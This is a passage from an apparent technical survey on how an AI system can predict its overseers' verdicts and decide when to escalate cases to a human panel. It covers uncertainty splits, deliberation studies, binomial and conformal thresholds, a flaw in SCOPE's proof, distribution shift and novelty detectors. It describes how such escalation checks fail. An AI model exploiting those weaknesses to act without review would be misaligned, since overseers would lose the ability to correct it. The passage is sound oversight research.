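Lail first tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose biases were known exactly. A nearly even die represents a divided panel. The model read a description of each die and forecast the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from no information to a strong hint. Lail then revealed up to ten actual rolls as labels.

The two terms separated well. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the forecast's actual error and 0.08 with the die's true entropy. The disagreement estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the true entropy and −0.12 with the error.

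The model's stated confidence did not track its error. Confidence averaged 91 out of 100 for dice the model had no information about and 0.4 for dice with the weakest hints, though the forecasts were about equally wrong (0.53 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 2). With strong hints the error was almost zero, but confidence averaged only 15. Perhaps the model treated a die with no description as fair. GPT-6's stated confidence did much better on the benchmarks in the previous section, but those questions each had a single correct label, while here the model had to rate its knowledge of a distribution.

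Lail made the dice test easier by telling the regression how informative each description was. The test also could not show that the split improves the choice of cases, because the judge forecast equal odds when it had no information, so plain entropy tracked its errors nearly as well (0.57).

Lail ran a harder test on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, setting aside half of each pair's labels to measure error. Each pair started with zero to ten visible labels. Lail then used each rule to choose 10% of the pairs to receive more labels.

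| How the rule picks pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. But sending the least-labelled pairs first did about as well as ranking by ignorance, and it needs no model. Lail's planned main comparison was between entropy and the value of one more verdict. Ranking by that value removed 12.7 units of error, but its lead over entropy was not statistically clear.

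The tie arose because the regression gave nearly every forecast a trust of about five labels, so the ignorance ranking mostly followed the label counts. When an AI predicts its overseer's verdict, a new case normally has no verdicts yet, so label counts cannot rank it against other new cases. If trust is also the same everywhere, ranking by ignorance is nearly the same as ranking by entropy. In Lail's simulations, the advantage of ranking by ignorance disappeared completely when all cases had equal trust and equal numbers of labels. The method can help with new cases only if the regression can identify which forecasts deserve less trust, and so far this has been tested only with the dice. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test it on human judgments.

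### Whether to deliberate on contested cases

Lail advises sending people the cases where the judge is ignorant, not those where annotators really disagree. This makes sense when the goal is to predict quick labels, since a 51st label on an evenly split case changes almost nothing. But the goal here is to predict the considered verdict, and a single deliberation could settle a split that thousands more quick labels would leave open.

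Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives this objection a mathematical basis. Young constructs a problem in which some questions have coin-flip labels and the rest all have the same label, a hidden bit that is either 0 or 1. No number of coin-flip labels reveals the bit, but one label from the other questions does. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data someone can collect. Similarly, quick labels could fail to reduce uncertainty that deliberated verdicts would reduce. Young also proves that disagreement among several separately trained networks, a common measure of ignorance, can fall to zero while the ignorance remains.

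Some of the disagreement in ChaosNLI appears to be reducible. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 of its pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them. Dropping labels that were now rejected by the annotators who had given them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and cut the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised agreement to 0.69 and cut the average to 1.28, though such a filter is bound to raise agreement. Some pairs still had more than one label after this filtering.

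Discussion can also make people more accurate. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put online workers who disagreed about a text into chat groups of two or three. One task was to detect sarcasm in product reviews, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. On the second task, where many cases had known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw how others had voted without discussing it, did not detectably improve, but those comparison groups had only about 25 people each. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence.

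Deliberation does not always reduce disagreement, however. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries. On 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, deliberation changed participants' positions relative to one another more than retaking the survey did. The spread of opinion shrank on some questions and grew on others. A predictor therefore cannot assume that deliberation will resolve a disagreement, or that quick agreement will last.

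Some changes of mind are also poor evidence of a better verdict. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,159 people in which some participants saw how divided Reddit users were over a moral dilemma, but saw no arguments. These participants switched verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. A panel that sees its own vote count early may converge for the same reason. To guard against this, members could record a verdict privately and exchange reasons before anyone sees a tally.

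A single overseer can also be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. Lail's model counts this inconsistency as disagreement, because it cannot be distinguished from differences between people with only one label per person. But as Keswani and colleagues point out, some changes come from fatigue or inattention and others from further reflection, and the choices alone do not show which.

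These studies are a reason to send some contested cases to the panel, at least until the operator knows how deliberation affects them. The operator could have the panel deliberate on a sample of each type of contested case and compare the results with the quick labels. If the panel usually stays split in the same proportions, later cases of that type can skip deliberation. One deliberation may also settle many cases. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three people discussed a disagreement and wrote a guideline, which the researchers added to the instructions for later annotators. Such guidelines might work best when the dispute comes from a vague definition.

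### When the panel stays split

Some panels will still be divided after deliberating, so the AI needs a procedure for those cases. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, has participants agree in advance on a decision rule, such as consensus, majority or a fallback, and record minority views.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) found weaknesses in several simple voting rules when parties who shared one model wanted to correct it in conflicting ways. Under a two-thirds majority of three parties, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the other two. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn and the model swung back and forth. Under unanimity, a mistaken party blocked the right correction in 32 of 200 random trials with noisy labels.

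Another approach is to change the proposal. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how an algorithm can search a menu of options, and random mixtures of them, using only yes-or-no answers from each stakeholder. The algorithm looks for an option or mixture that everyone accepts, or for proof that none exists.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific outcome. If people's wishes were too unpredictable, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. In a clarification quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, he adds that where reflection could lead people to several different conclusions, the AI should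 keep options open instead of choosing between them.

An overseer could turn this into a rule that the AI may take an action that is hard to reverse only if at least two thirds of the overseers would approve, and otherwise takes a reversible default. In the earlier example, the case with 25 approvals and 25 rejections has less than a 1% chance of reaching two thirds, assuming that all the overseers vote and that the verdicts came from deliberation, so the AI can confidently take the default without asking anyone. For the 50/50 case with no verdicts, the chance is about 23%, so asking the panel could still change what the AI does. Under a bare majority rule, the chance of approval would be 50% in both cases.

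## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

A confidence score puts cases in order, but the operator still has to choose the point at which the system stops acting and asks. Chow's rule, from the 1970 work on the reject option, chooses it by cost. The system should ask whenever

chance of error × harm of an error > cost of asking.

Suppose a wrong action does 500 units of harm and asking the overseer to deliberate does 30. The break-even point is 30/500, so the system should ask when the chance of error is above 6%. Acting does 50 units of harm on average when the chance of error is 10%, but only 10 when it is 2%. If a wrong action could do 30,000 units of harm, the break-even point falls to 0.1%, so the threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong action could do.

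The rule does not account for the panel's own mistakes. It also works only if the predictor's confidence is calibrated, and the operator cannot determine that from the scores alone.

Later research therefore looked for thresholds that an operator can check against known verdicts. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory in 2010 under the name selective classification, which studies the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure for neural networks that guarantees an error rate among accepted cases. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they guaranteed at most 2% error with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the test images. (An answer was five guesses, and it counted as right if one of them was.)

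A guaranteed error rate is an average over all accepted cases, so it does not replace Chow's rule. Suppose 9,000 cases each have a 4% chance of error and 1,000 each have a 20% chance. Accepting all of them gives an expected error rate of 5.6%, which meets a 6% target. But asking about the 1,000 riskier cases would cost 30,000 and prevent about 200 errors that would cost 100,000 in total.

### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

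*Trust or Escalate* sets its threshold with a calibration set, which is a set of cases with known verdicts that the operator has held back from training. The operator chooses a target error rate α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that misses the target. Then:

1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the calibration cases it accepts (n) and the errors among them (k).
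2. Find the highest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the upper bound R⁺ = max{R : P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.
3. If R⁺ is at most α, loosen the threshold slightly and test again.
4. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

For a single threshold chosen in advance, each accepted calibration case is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability equal to the true selective risk. If that risk is above α, the probability of seeing few enough errors to pass is at most δ.

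Testing the thresholds in a fixed order preserves this guarantee, which testing many thresholds would normally weaken because a bad one might pass by luck. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true risk is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the error rate does not fall steadily as confidence rises, a problem that Jin and colleagues found with real judges. In that case the test may stop early, which reduces coverage.

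With a 10% target and δ = 0.1, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 calibration cases fails even if it makes no errors, because 0.9²¹ is above 0.1. The operator can avoid this by checking the scores of unlabelled cases beforehand and choosing a starting threshold that will accept enough cases.

Another solution is a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among the thresholds. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this for a list of thresholds fixed in advance. The correction lets the operator skip a threshold that fails, but it makes each test harder to pass. With 50 thresholds, each gets δ = 0.002, and the smallest error-free sample that can certify 10% rises from 22 cases to 59. But the algorithm printed in the paper tests every threshold at the full δ, so an operator who copied it would not have the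 guarantee the theorem proves.

### Passing uncertain cases to stronger judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi also apply the test to a cascade of judges, a method they call cascaded selective evaluation. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and the system abstains if the last model's confidence is also below its threshold.

The operator calibrates each judge only on the cases that the earlier judges escalated, and divides δ equally among the judges. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if every judge meets the target, the cascade does too. The chance that at least one judge misses the target is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ.

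They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 0.1 and about 400 or 500 calibration cases. The table compares the cascade with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4 alone. One accepts any verdict whose confidence is at least the target agreement. The other picks the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration cases, without allowing for sampling error.

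| Dataset and target agreement with people | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | Confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | Best fit to calibration cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Cascade with binomial test | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | Best fit to calibration cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Cascade with binomial test | 63.2% | 91.0% |
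| Auto-J, 80% | Confidence at face value | 72.0% | 2.4% |
| | Best fit to calibration cases | 42.9% | 56.5% |
| | Cascade with binomial test | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Thresholds set with the binomial test met their targets about as often as the theory requires. Thresholds fitted to the calibration cases missed the target about half the time, as expected of a method that aims exactly at it. The cascade covered about as many cases as GPT-4 did with the fitted threshold, and on Chatbot Arena GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's judgments.

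The cases that the cascade left undecided were also harder for people. In a sample from Chatbot Arena, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90% on the cases the cascade decided.

### Conformal prediction and SCOPE's rule

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, sets its threshold with conformal prediction. This family of methods assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. If an operator scores 99 calibration cases and a new case in the same way, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, whatever the scores measure.

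The classic use of this fact is to build a set of answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, a system could accept a case and act when the set contains one verdict, and ask when it contains both, but this does not control the error rate among accepted cases. A set that contains both verdicts is never wrong, so if 60% of the sets contain both, all of the permitted 10% of misses could fall among the other 40% of cases, and a quarter of the accepted forecasts would be wrong.

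SCOPE aims at the accepted cases directly. Let eᵢ be 1 if the forecast on calibration case i is wrong and 0 if it is right. A threshold passes if

Σ (eᵢ − α) ≤ −1,

where the sum covers only the calibration cases that the threshold accepts. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that passes, following a rule from *LEC* (2025), a method for selective prediction and for routing cases between models. With a 10% target, each correct forecast lowers the sum by 0.1 and each error raises it by 0.9. Rearranged, the condition is (k + 1)/n ≤ α, so the rule adds one imaginary error to the real ones and checks whether the error rate still meets the target.

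The imaginary error stands for the new case. The calibration cases sum to at most −1, and the new case can add at most 1 − α, so the total over all n + 1 cases is below zero. Badshah and colleagues then argue that each case was equally likely to be the new one, so the expected value for the new case is also below zero. That would mean the expected number of errors among accepted cases is less than α times the expected number of accepted cases.

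### One case under both rules

Suppose a threshold accepts 60 calibration cases, 5 of which are errors, and the target error rate is 10%. SCOPE's sum is 55 × (−0.1) + 5 × 0.9 = −1, which exactly meets its limit, so the threshold passes. The observed error rate is 8.3%, but the binomial upper bound at 90% confidence is about 15%, so the threshold fails the test in *Trust or Escalate*. If the true error rate were 15%, five or fewer errors would still occur about one time in ten.

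This table shows the most errors that each rule permits for a 10% target, with the binomial test at 90% confidence:

| Accepted calibration cases | SCOPE | Binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 200 | 19 | 14 |
| 600 | 59 | 50 |

The rules differ because they provide different guarantees. SCOPE's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If many operators each drew their own set, their combined error rate on accepted cases would be at most 10%, but some could have a 15% error rate for as long as they used their threshold. With the binomial test, at least nine in ten operators would have a true error rate of 10% or less. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the system for months has only one calibration set, so the binomial guarantee is more useful, although the system usually accepts fewer cases under it.

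Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with four judges on three benchmarks, averaging over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration cases each. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted cases was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. Coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. With a 5% target, the smallest judge accepted only 1.8% of the MT-Bench cases.

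The paper does not report how many splits met the target. Since the averages were just below 10%, many individual splits probably exceeded it. The comparison with simpler thresholds also changes both the thresholding method and the score. SCOPE used Bidirectional Preference Entropy, while the simpler thresholds used ordinary token probabilities, so some of SCOPE's advantage in coverage may come from the better score.

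### A gap in the proof

SCOPE's guarantee does not always hold. Suppose the confidence score is useless, and every case has an 11% chance of error whatever its score. Any threshold then gives an 11% error rate on new accepted cases, so none meets a 10% target. But SCOPE can still find a threshold that passes for that target if the ten most confident calibration cases are all correct, which happens 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰).

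The step that treats every case as equally likely to be the new one is mistaken. The operator fitted the threshold to the calibration cases and not to the new case, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with the others once the threshold is set. Ordinary conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss, has the same asymmetry. It avoids the problem by requiring each case's loss to move in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. SCOPE's loss does not meet this condition, because rejecting an error lowers the sum and rejecting a correct forecast raises it.

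Several papers from 2026 deal with this problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for losses of this kind. He shows that the damage depends on how stable the threshold is. For a rule that picks the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is at most α, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most

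β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where n is now the size of the whole calibration set, and K is the furthest that the cutoff moves in the ranking when someone removes one case. For the error rate among accepted cases, this gives a limit of α + β/coverage. K is small when the score ranks errors well. It can be large when the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of thresholds, as it does with the useless score.

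Operators can estimate β by resampling their calibration cases. Angelopoulos did this for an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, and found β = 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% with the uncorrected rule and just over 90% with the corrected one. A high-probability method like the binomial test was much more conservative. So the gap in the proof may matter little in practice if the score is good, but an operator has to check the score first.

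*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives another bound on the excess risk, for thresholds chosen from a finite list. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, the usual way of selecting a threshold cannot be guaranteed to avoid this excess.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. Their rule also selects a threshold only if every stricter one passes, which removes thresholds that look good by chance. With a 15% target, the average error rates were 14.3% on a conversational question set and 13.8% on a medical one. The rule accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than Hoeffding's high-probability bound did,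 but Hoeffding's bound is looser than the exact binomial one.

An operator can also avoid the problem by limiting unflagged errors as a share of all cases instead of accepted cases. That share cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the rule (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01 permits nine unflagged errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases a month, a 1% limit means at most 100 unflagged errors a month on average. The operator then knows how much harm to expect in total, but knows little about the reliability of each accepted forecast when coverage is low. If the system accepts only 5% of cases, a fifth of those forecasts could be wrong.

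### More evidence and more options

An unsure predictor can sometimes look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model judged whether answers to factual questions were correct. If its uncertainty was above one threshold, it searched the web and judged again, and it abstained only if its new uncertainty was above a second threshold. With a 20% error target, searching raised a Qwen3-8B judge's coverage on one set of questions from 7% to 82%. An AI predicting its overseer's verdicts might similarly search the overseer's past decisions.

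The researchers returned to the binomial bound for this system, but their proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In the main experiments they searched all pairs, up to a million with 1,000 calibration cases, for the one with the most coverage. A more cautious variant divides δ among all the pairs. Averaged over 100 splits, the error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, but this average does not show how often a single calibration set leads to a pair whose error rate exceeds the target. On HotpotQA, a set of hard questions that require combining several facts, no judge could accept more than 2% of the cases under a strict 5% target.

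Other work extends the guarantees to longer lists of options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had judges choose the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses. With so many options the judge's probability is spread thinly, and high confidence becomes a worse guide to whether people would agree. Their method has two stages:

- Conformal prediction cuts the options to a shortlist that contains people's favourite at least 90% of the time.
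- A binomial test then sets a confidence threshold for choosing one response from the shortlist with at most 10% error.

The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement. It also depends on an assumption, which the paper's data support, that the shortlist misses the favourite less often when the judge is more confident.

With ten responses, the paper reports that the two-stage method met the target in more than 90% of runs, while a single threshold did so in only 48% to 79%. These success rates do not fit the paper's other figures. For the largest judge on one dataset, the single-threshold method averaged 86% agreement with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, yet it reportedly fell below 81% in about a fifth of runs. With that average and spread, at most about 8% of runs could fall that low. A strict test in a fixed order should also keep its guarantee when confidence is unreliable, and lose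 only coverage. The reported gains in coverage, such as from 56% to 70% for the same judge on summaries, are more plausible, but they come from the same experiments.

### How many verdicts a guarantee takes

Low error rates need many calibration cases, however good the predictor is. If an operator checks n accepted cases and finds no errors, the binomial bound certifies an error rate of α at 95% confidence when

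(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This takes 299 considered verdicts for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. At five hours a case, that is about 1,500 and 15,000 hours. A guarantee therefore takes the most work for high-stakes actions like the one at the start of this section, which has a break-even point of 0.1%. The verdicts must also be on accepted cases, so the panel's verdicts on flagged cases don't count.

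A single error among the 299 cases raises the number needed to support the 1% limit to 473. Even a predictor with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true error rate of about 0.075%. An operator with few verdicts to test on may therefore have to reject a predictor that is good enough.

### Averages can hide a group

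All of these guarantees concern the average error rate over accepted cases. Suppose 95% of accepted cases have a 1% error rate and the other 5% have a 40% error rate. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, which meets a 3% target. But about two thirds of the errors fall in the 5% of cases with the high error rate. If those cases are about medical treatment, the system is unsafe for medicine even though the guarantee holds.

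Large differences of this kind occur in practice. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Conformal guarantees are "distribution-free", which means they hold whatever process generates the cases. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows why an operator can't have such a guarantee for every individual case. The paper studies sets of possible answers, but similar reasoning applies to accepting and abstaining. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in the considered verdict on one case, which is unlike anything in the calibration set. The calibration data are identical in both worlds, so the system does the same thing in both. If it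 accepts its forecast, it is wrong in one of them. A system with a guarantee for every case in every possible world could therefore never accept a case like this.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group above a certain size, but this is almost as demanding. If a group can be any 5% of accepted cases, all the errors might fall in one group, so keeping every group's error rate at or below 10% would require an overall error rate of at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. They proved that no distribution-free method for producing sets of answers can do much better than applying this stricter overall target.

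The usual alternative is to define the groups in advance, for example by topic or type of action, and set a separate threshold for each. Each group then needs its own verdicts. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 certificates are right, requires 597 verdicts per group with no prediction errors, or 11,940 in total. The operator could instead merge groups, or send every case in a small group to the panel.

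Groups can also overlap. Angelopoulos used a simple regression on 1,000 cases and five overlapping groups, defined by race and sex, to adjust a score that predicts whether people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend. The adjusted predictions were close to unbiased on average in all five groups. His bound is weaker for rarer groups, and it limits the average bias of the predictions, not how many accepted forecasts are wrong. None of these methods protects groups that the user hasn't specified.

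### Calibrating on quick labels

A statistical guarantee applies only to the kind of label in the calibration set. Annotators can produce thousands of quick labels in the time that a panel needs for a few hundred considered verdicts, but calibrating on quick labels gives no guarantee about considered verdicts.

Suppose an operator has certified, with a very large sample, that accepted forecasts match quick verdicts 95% of the time. Suppose also that quick verdicts on these cases differ from considered ones 15% of the time. With yes-or-no verdicts, a forecast is wrong about the considered verdict if it differs from the quick verdict or the quick verdict differs from the considered one, but not both, because two differences cancel out. The error rate against considered verdicts is therefore

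5% + 15% − 2 × (share of cases with both differences).

At most 5% of cases can have both kinds of difference, so the error rate is between 10% and 20%. It is 10% if the predictor departs from the quick verdict only where deliberation would overturn it, and 20% if the predictor departs only where deliberation would uphold it. If the two kinds of difference are independent, the error rate is 18.5%. More quick labels cannot narrow this range, but with considered verdicts on 300 randomly chosen accepted cases, the operator could estimate the error rate to within about 4 or 5 percentage points.

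Quick verdicts can still supplement considered ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats expert ratings as the quantity to estimate and cheap model ratings as extra measurements, and calculates how many of each an evaluation needs. An operator could use quick verdicts in the same way by measuring the forecasts' error rate against them on a large sample, then using a small sample with both kinds of verdict to estimate how much to correct that rate.

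How many deliberations this saves depends on how often quick and considered verdicts differ. In the example above it would save few or none, because the quick verdicts are wrong about as often as the forecasts are. If quick verdicts differed from considered ones only 2% of the time, and the forecasts were wrong 10% of the time, the operator would need roughly a quarter as many deliberations for the same precision.

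## Detecting cases unlike those the overseer has judged

An AI system will sometimes meet a kind of case that its overseer has never judged. Researchers call these cases novel, or out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the cases used to train and calibrate the predictor. The predictor's confidence may stay high on them, because developers fit the confidence score to cases that have verdicts, and this fitting does not force the score to fall on other kinds of cases.

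*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs. Its probabilities for the two labels must sum to 1, so it cannot answer "neither". If a picture of an airplane contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. A predictor that can only choose between "approve" and "reject" has the same limitation.

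### High confidence on unfamiliar law

In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three AI products 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10 on each (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). Fifty concerned settled doctrine, and the other ten concerned remedies that a 2018 amendment had changed. The amendment was old enough to appear in the models' training data, but far more judgments predated it.

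| Product | Correct on settled doctrine (of 50) | Correct on amended law (of 10) | All errors | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 40 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 36 | 5 | 19 | 19 |

Escalating every answer with confidence below 9 would have caught none of Meta AI's errors. In one problem, it treated a disputed question about an amendment as settled with a confidence of 10, although India's Supreme Court had recalled the relevant ruling in late 2024.

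John and colleagues suspect that the models, none of which is current, followed the larger body of older judgments, but their data can't establish this. Each product got only one more problem wrong on the amended law than on the ten problems about damages and contract terms. Most of Meta AI's confident errors were on settled doctrine, so the test is better evidence of general overconfidence than of an effect of novelty. The prompt also told the models to act as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

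### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The statistical guarantees for the thresholds in the previous section assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows where the standard conformal proof uses this assumption, known formally as exchangeability. The proof needs it only to establish that a new score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. The remaining steps are facts about sorted numbers and hold for any cases.

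If the new cases come from a source with higher scores, a new score might fall in the top tenth of ranks 30% of the time, which would reduce the guaranteed 90% coverage to 70%. The binomial test in *Trust or Escalate* has a similar weakness, because cases from a new source may have a different error rate than the calibration cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections to build ranges meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ranges contained it 90.2% of the time on ordinary test records, but 82.2% of the time when the test set overrepresented certain frequencies and airflow conditions.

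Some shifts do little harm. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi tested one by splitting Chatbot Arena, a collection of user questions with pairs of chatbot responses, into two sets with no response models in common. They calibrated their cascade of judges on one set and tested it on the other. At every target from 70% to 90% agreement with people, the cascade met the target in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. Coverage was lower with the shift, at 55.4% rather than 63.2% for the 85% target. For the 90% target, it was only 31.8%.

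This was a mild shift. Both sets contained questions from users of the same site and human preferences from the same source. The researchers also divided the data at random, so neither set should have been systematically harder. The result suggests that an operator can keep a threshold when a new chatbot writes the responses. It is weak evidence about new kinds of questions or questions that people judge by different standards.

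### Reweighting and online adjustment

An operator who knows how the mix of cases has changed can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration cases. Suppose 30 of 300 calibration cases are medical, and the predictor is wrong on 20% of medical cases and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. If half of next month's cases are medical, the same predictor's error rate rises to 11%.

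Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration case by

w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among calibration cases).

Each medical case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other case gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. In the noise experiment, weighting with the true ratios brought coverage back to 90.8%. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is roughly (Σw)²/Σw² by a common rule of thumb. In the medical example, the 300 verdicts have an effective sample size of only about 108.

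Reweighting requires that the overseer would still give the same verdicts on the same cases. The operator must also know the ratios, or estimate them from many unlabelled new cases. Most importantly, every kind of new case must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the panel has never judged a medical case, there are no medical verdicts to reweight. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard method assumes the new mix of cases does not depend on the calibration data, which may not be true when the AI itself searches for actions that score well.

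When cases drift gradually, the operator can give recent verdicts more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which extends the approach to other kinds of loss, the bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here α is the permitted miss rate, wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution changes if calibration case i swaps places with the new case. The value of dᵢ is 0 for exchangeable cases and at most 1.

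Suppose an operator has 200 old verdicts with d = 0.2 and 100 recent ones with d = 0.02, and aims for 90% coverage. With equal weights, the bound guarantees only 76%. Cutting the weight of the old verdicts to 0.1 raises the guarantee to 85%. In practice, the operator has to choose the weights without knowing the distances, because they depend on verdicts that haven't been given yet.

An online method avoids assumptions about where cases come from by moving the threshold as verdicts arrive. For a 5% error target, the operator might raise the threshold by 0.019 whenever a review finds that an accepted forecast was wrong, and lower it by 0.001 whenever the forecast was right. Starting from 0.80, after T reviews and k errors the threshold is

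0.80 + 0.02k − 0.001T.

The system accepts nothing once the threshold passes 1, so the threshold never exceeds 1.019. Therefore, k is at most 0.05T + 10.95. Whatever the cases are, the number of errors found in review will exceed what the target allows by at most about 11.

But adjusting the threshold this way requires verdicts on accepted cases, which the system is supposed to handle without people. If the panel reviews one accepted case in a hundred, the system may make about a hundred times as many excess errors before the threshold adjusts as it would if the panel reviewed them all. And if the predictor assigns near-certainty to its wrong forecasts on a new kind of case, the threshold has to rise until the system accepts almost nothing.

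### Four kinds of detector

Another approach is to detect novel cases directly and send them to the panel. Researchers have developed four main kinds of detector:

- **Low maximum probability** flags a case when the predictor's most likely verdict has a low probability.
- **Distance** flags a case when the model's internal representation of it is far from those of known cases.
- **Density models** learn how probable each possible case is among familiar cases, and flag improbable ones.
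- **Ensemble disagreement** flags a case when several separately trained predictors give different forecasts.

A small example shows how the distance method works. Suppose an AI assistant forecasts whether a panel would approve requests to see a colleague's calendar, and represents each request internally as two numbers, x₁ and x₂. (Real models use hundreds or thousands.) Past approved requests cluster around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, divides each gap by the standard deviation:

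d = √[((x₁ − 2)/1)² + (x₂/0.5)²]

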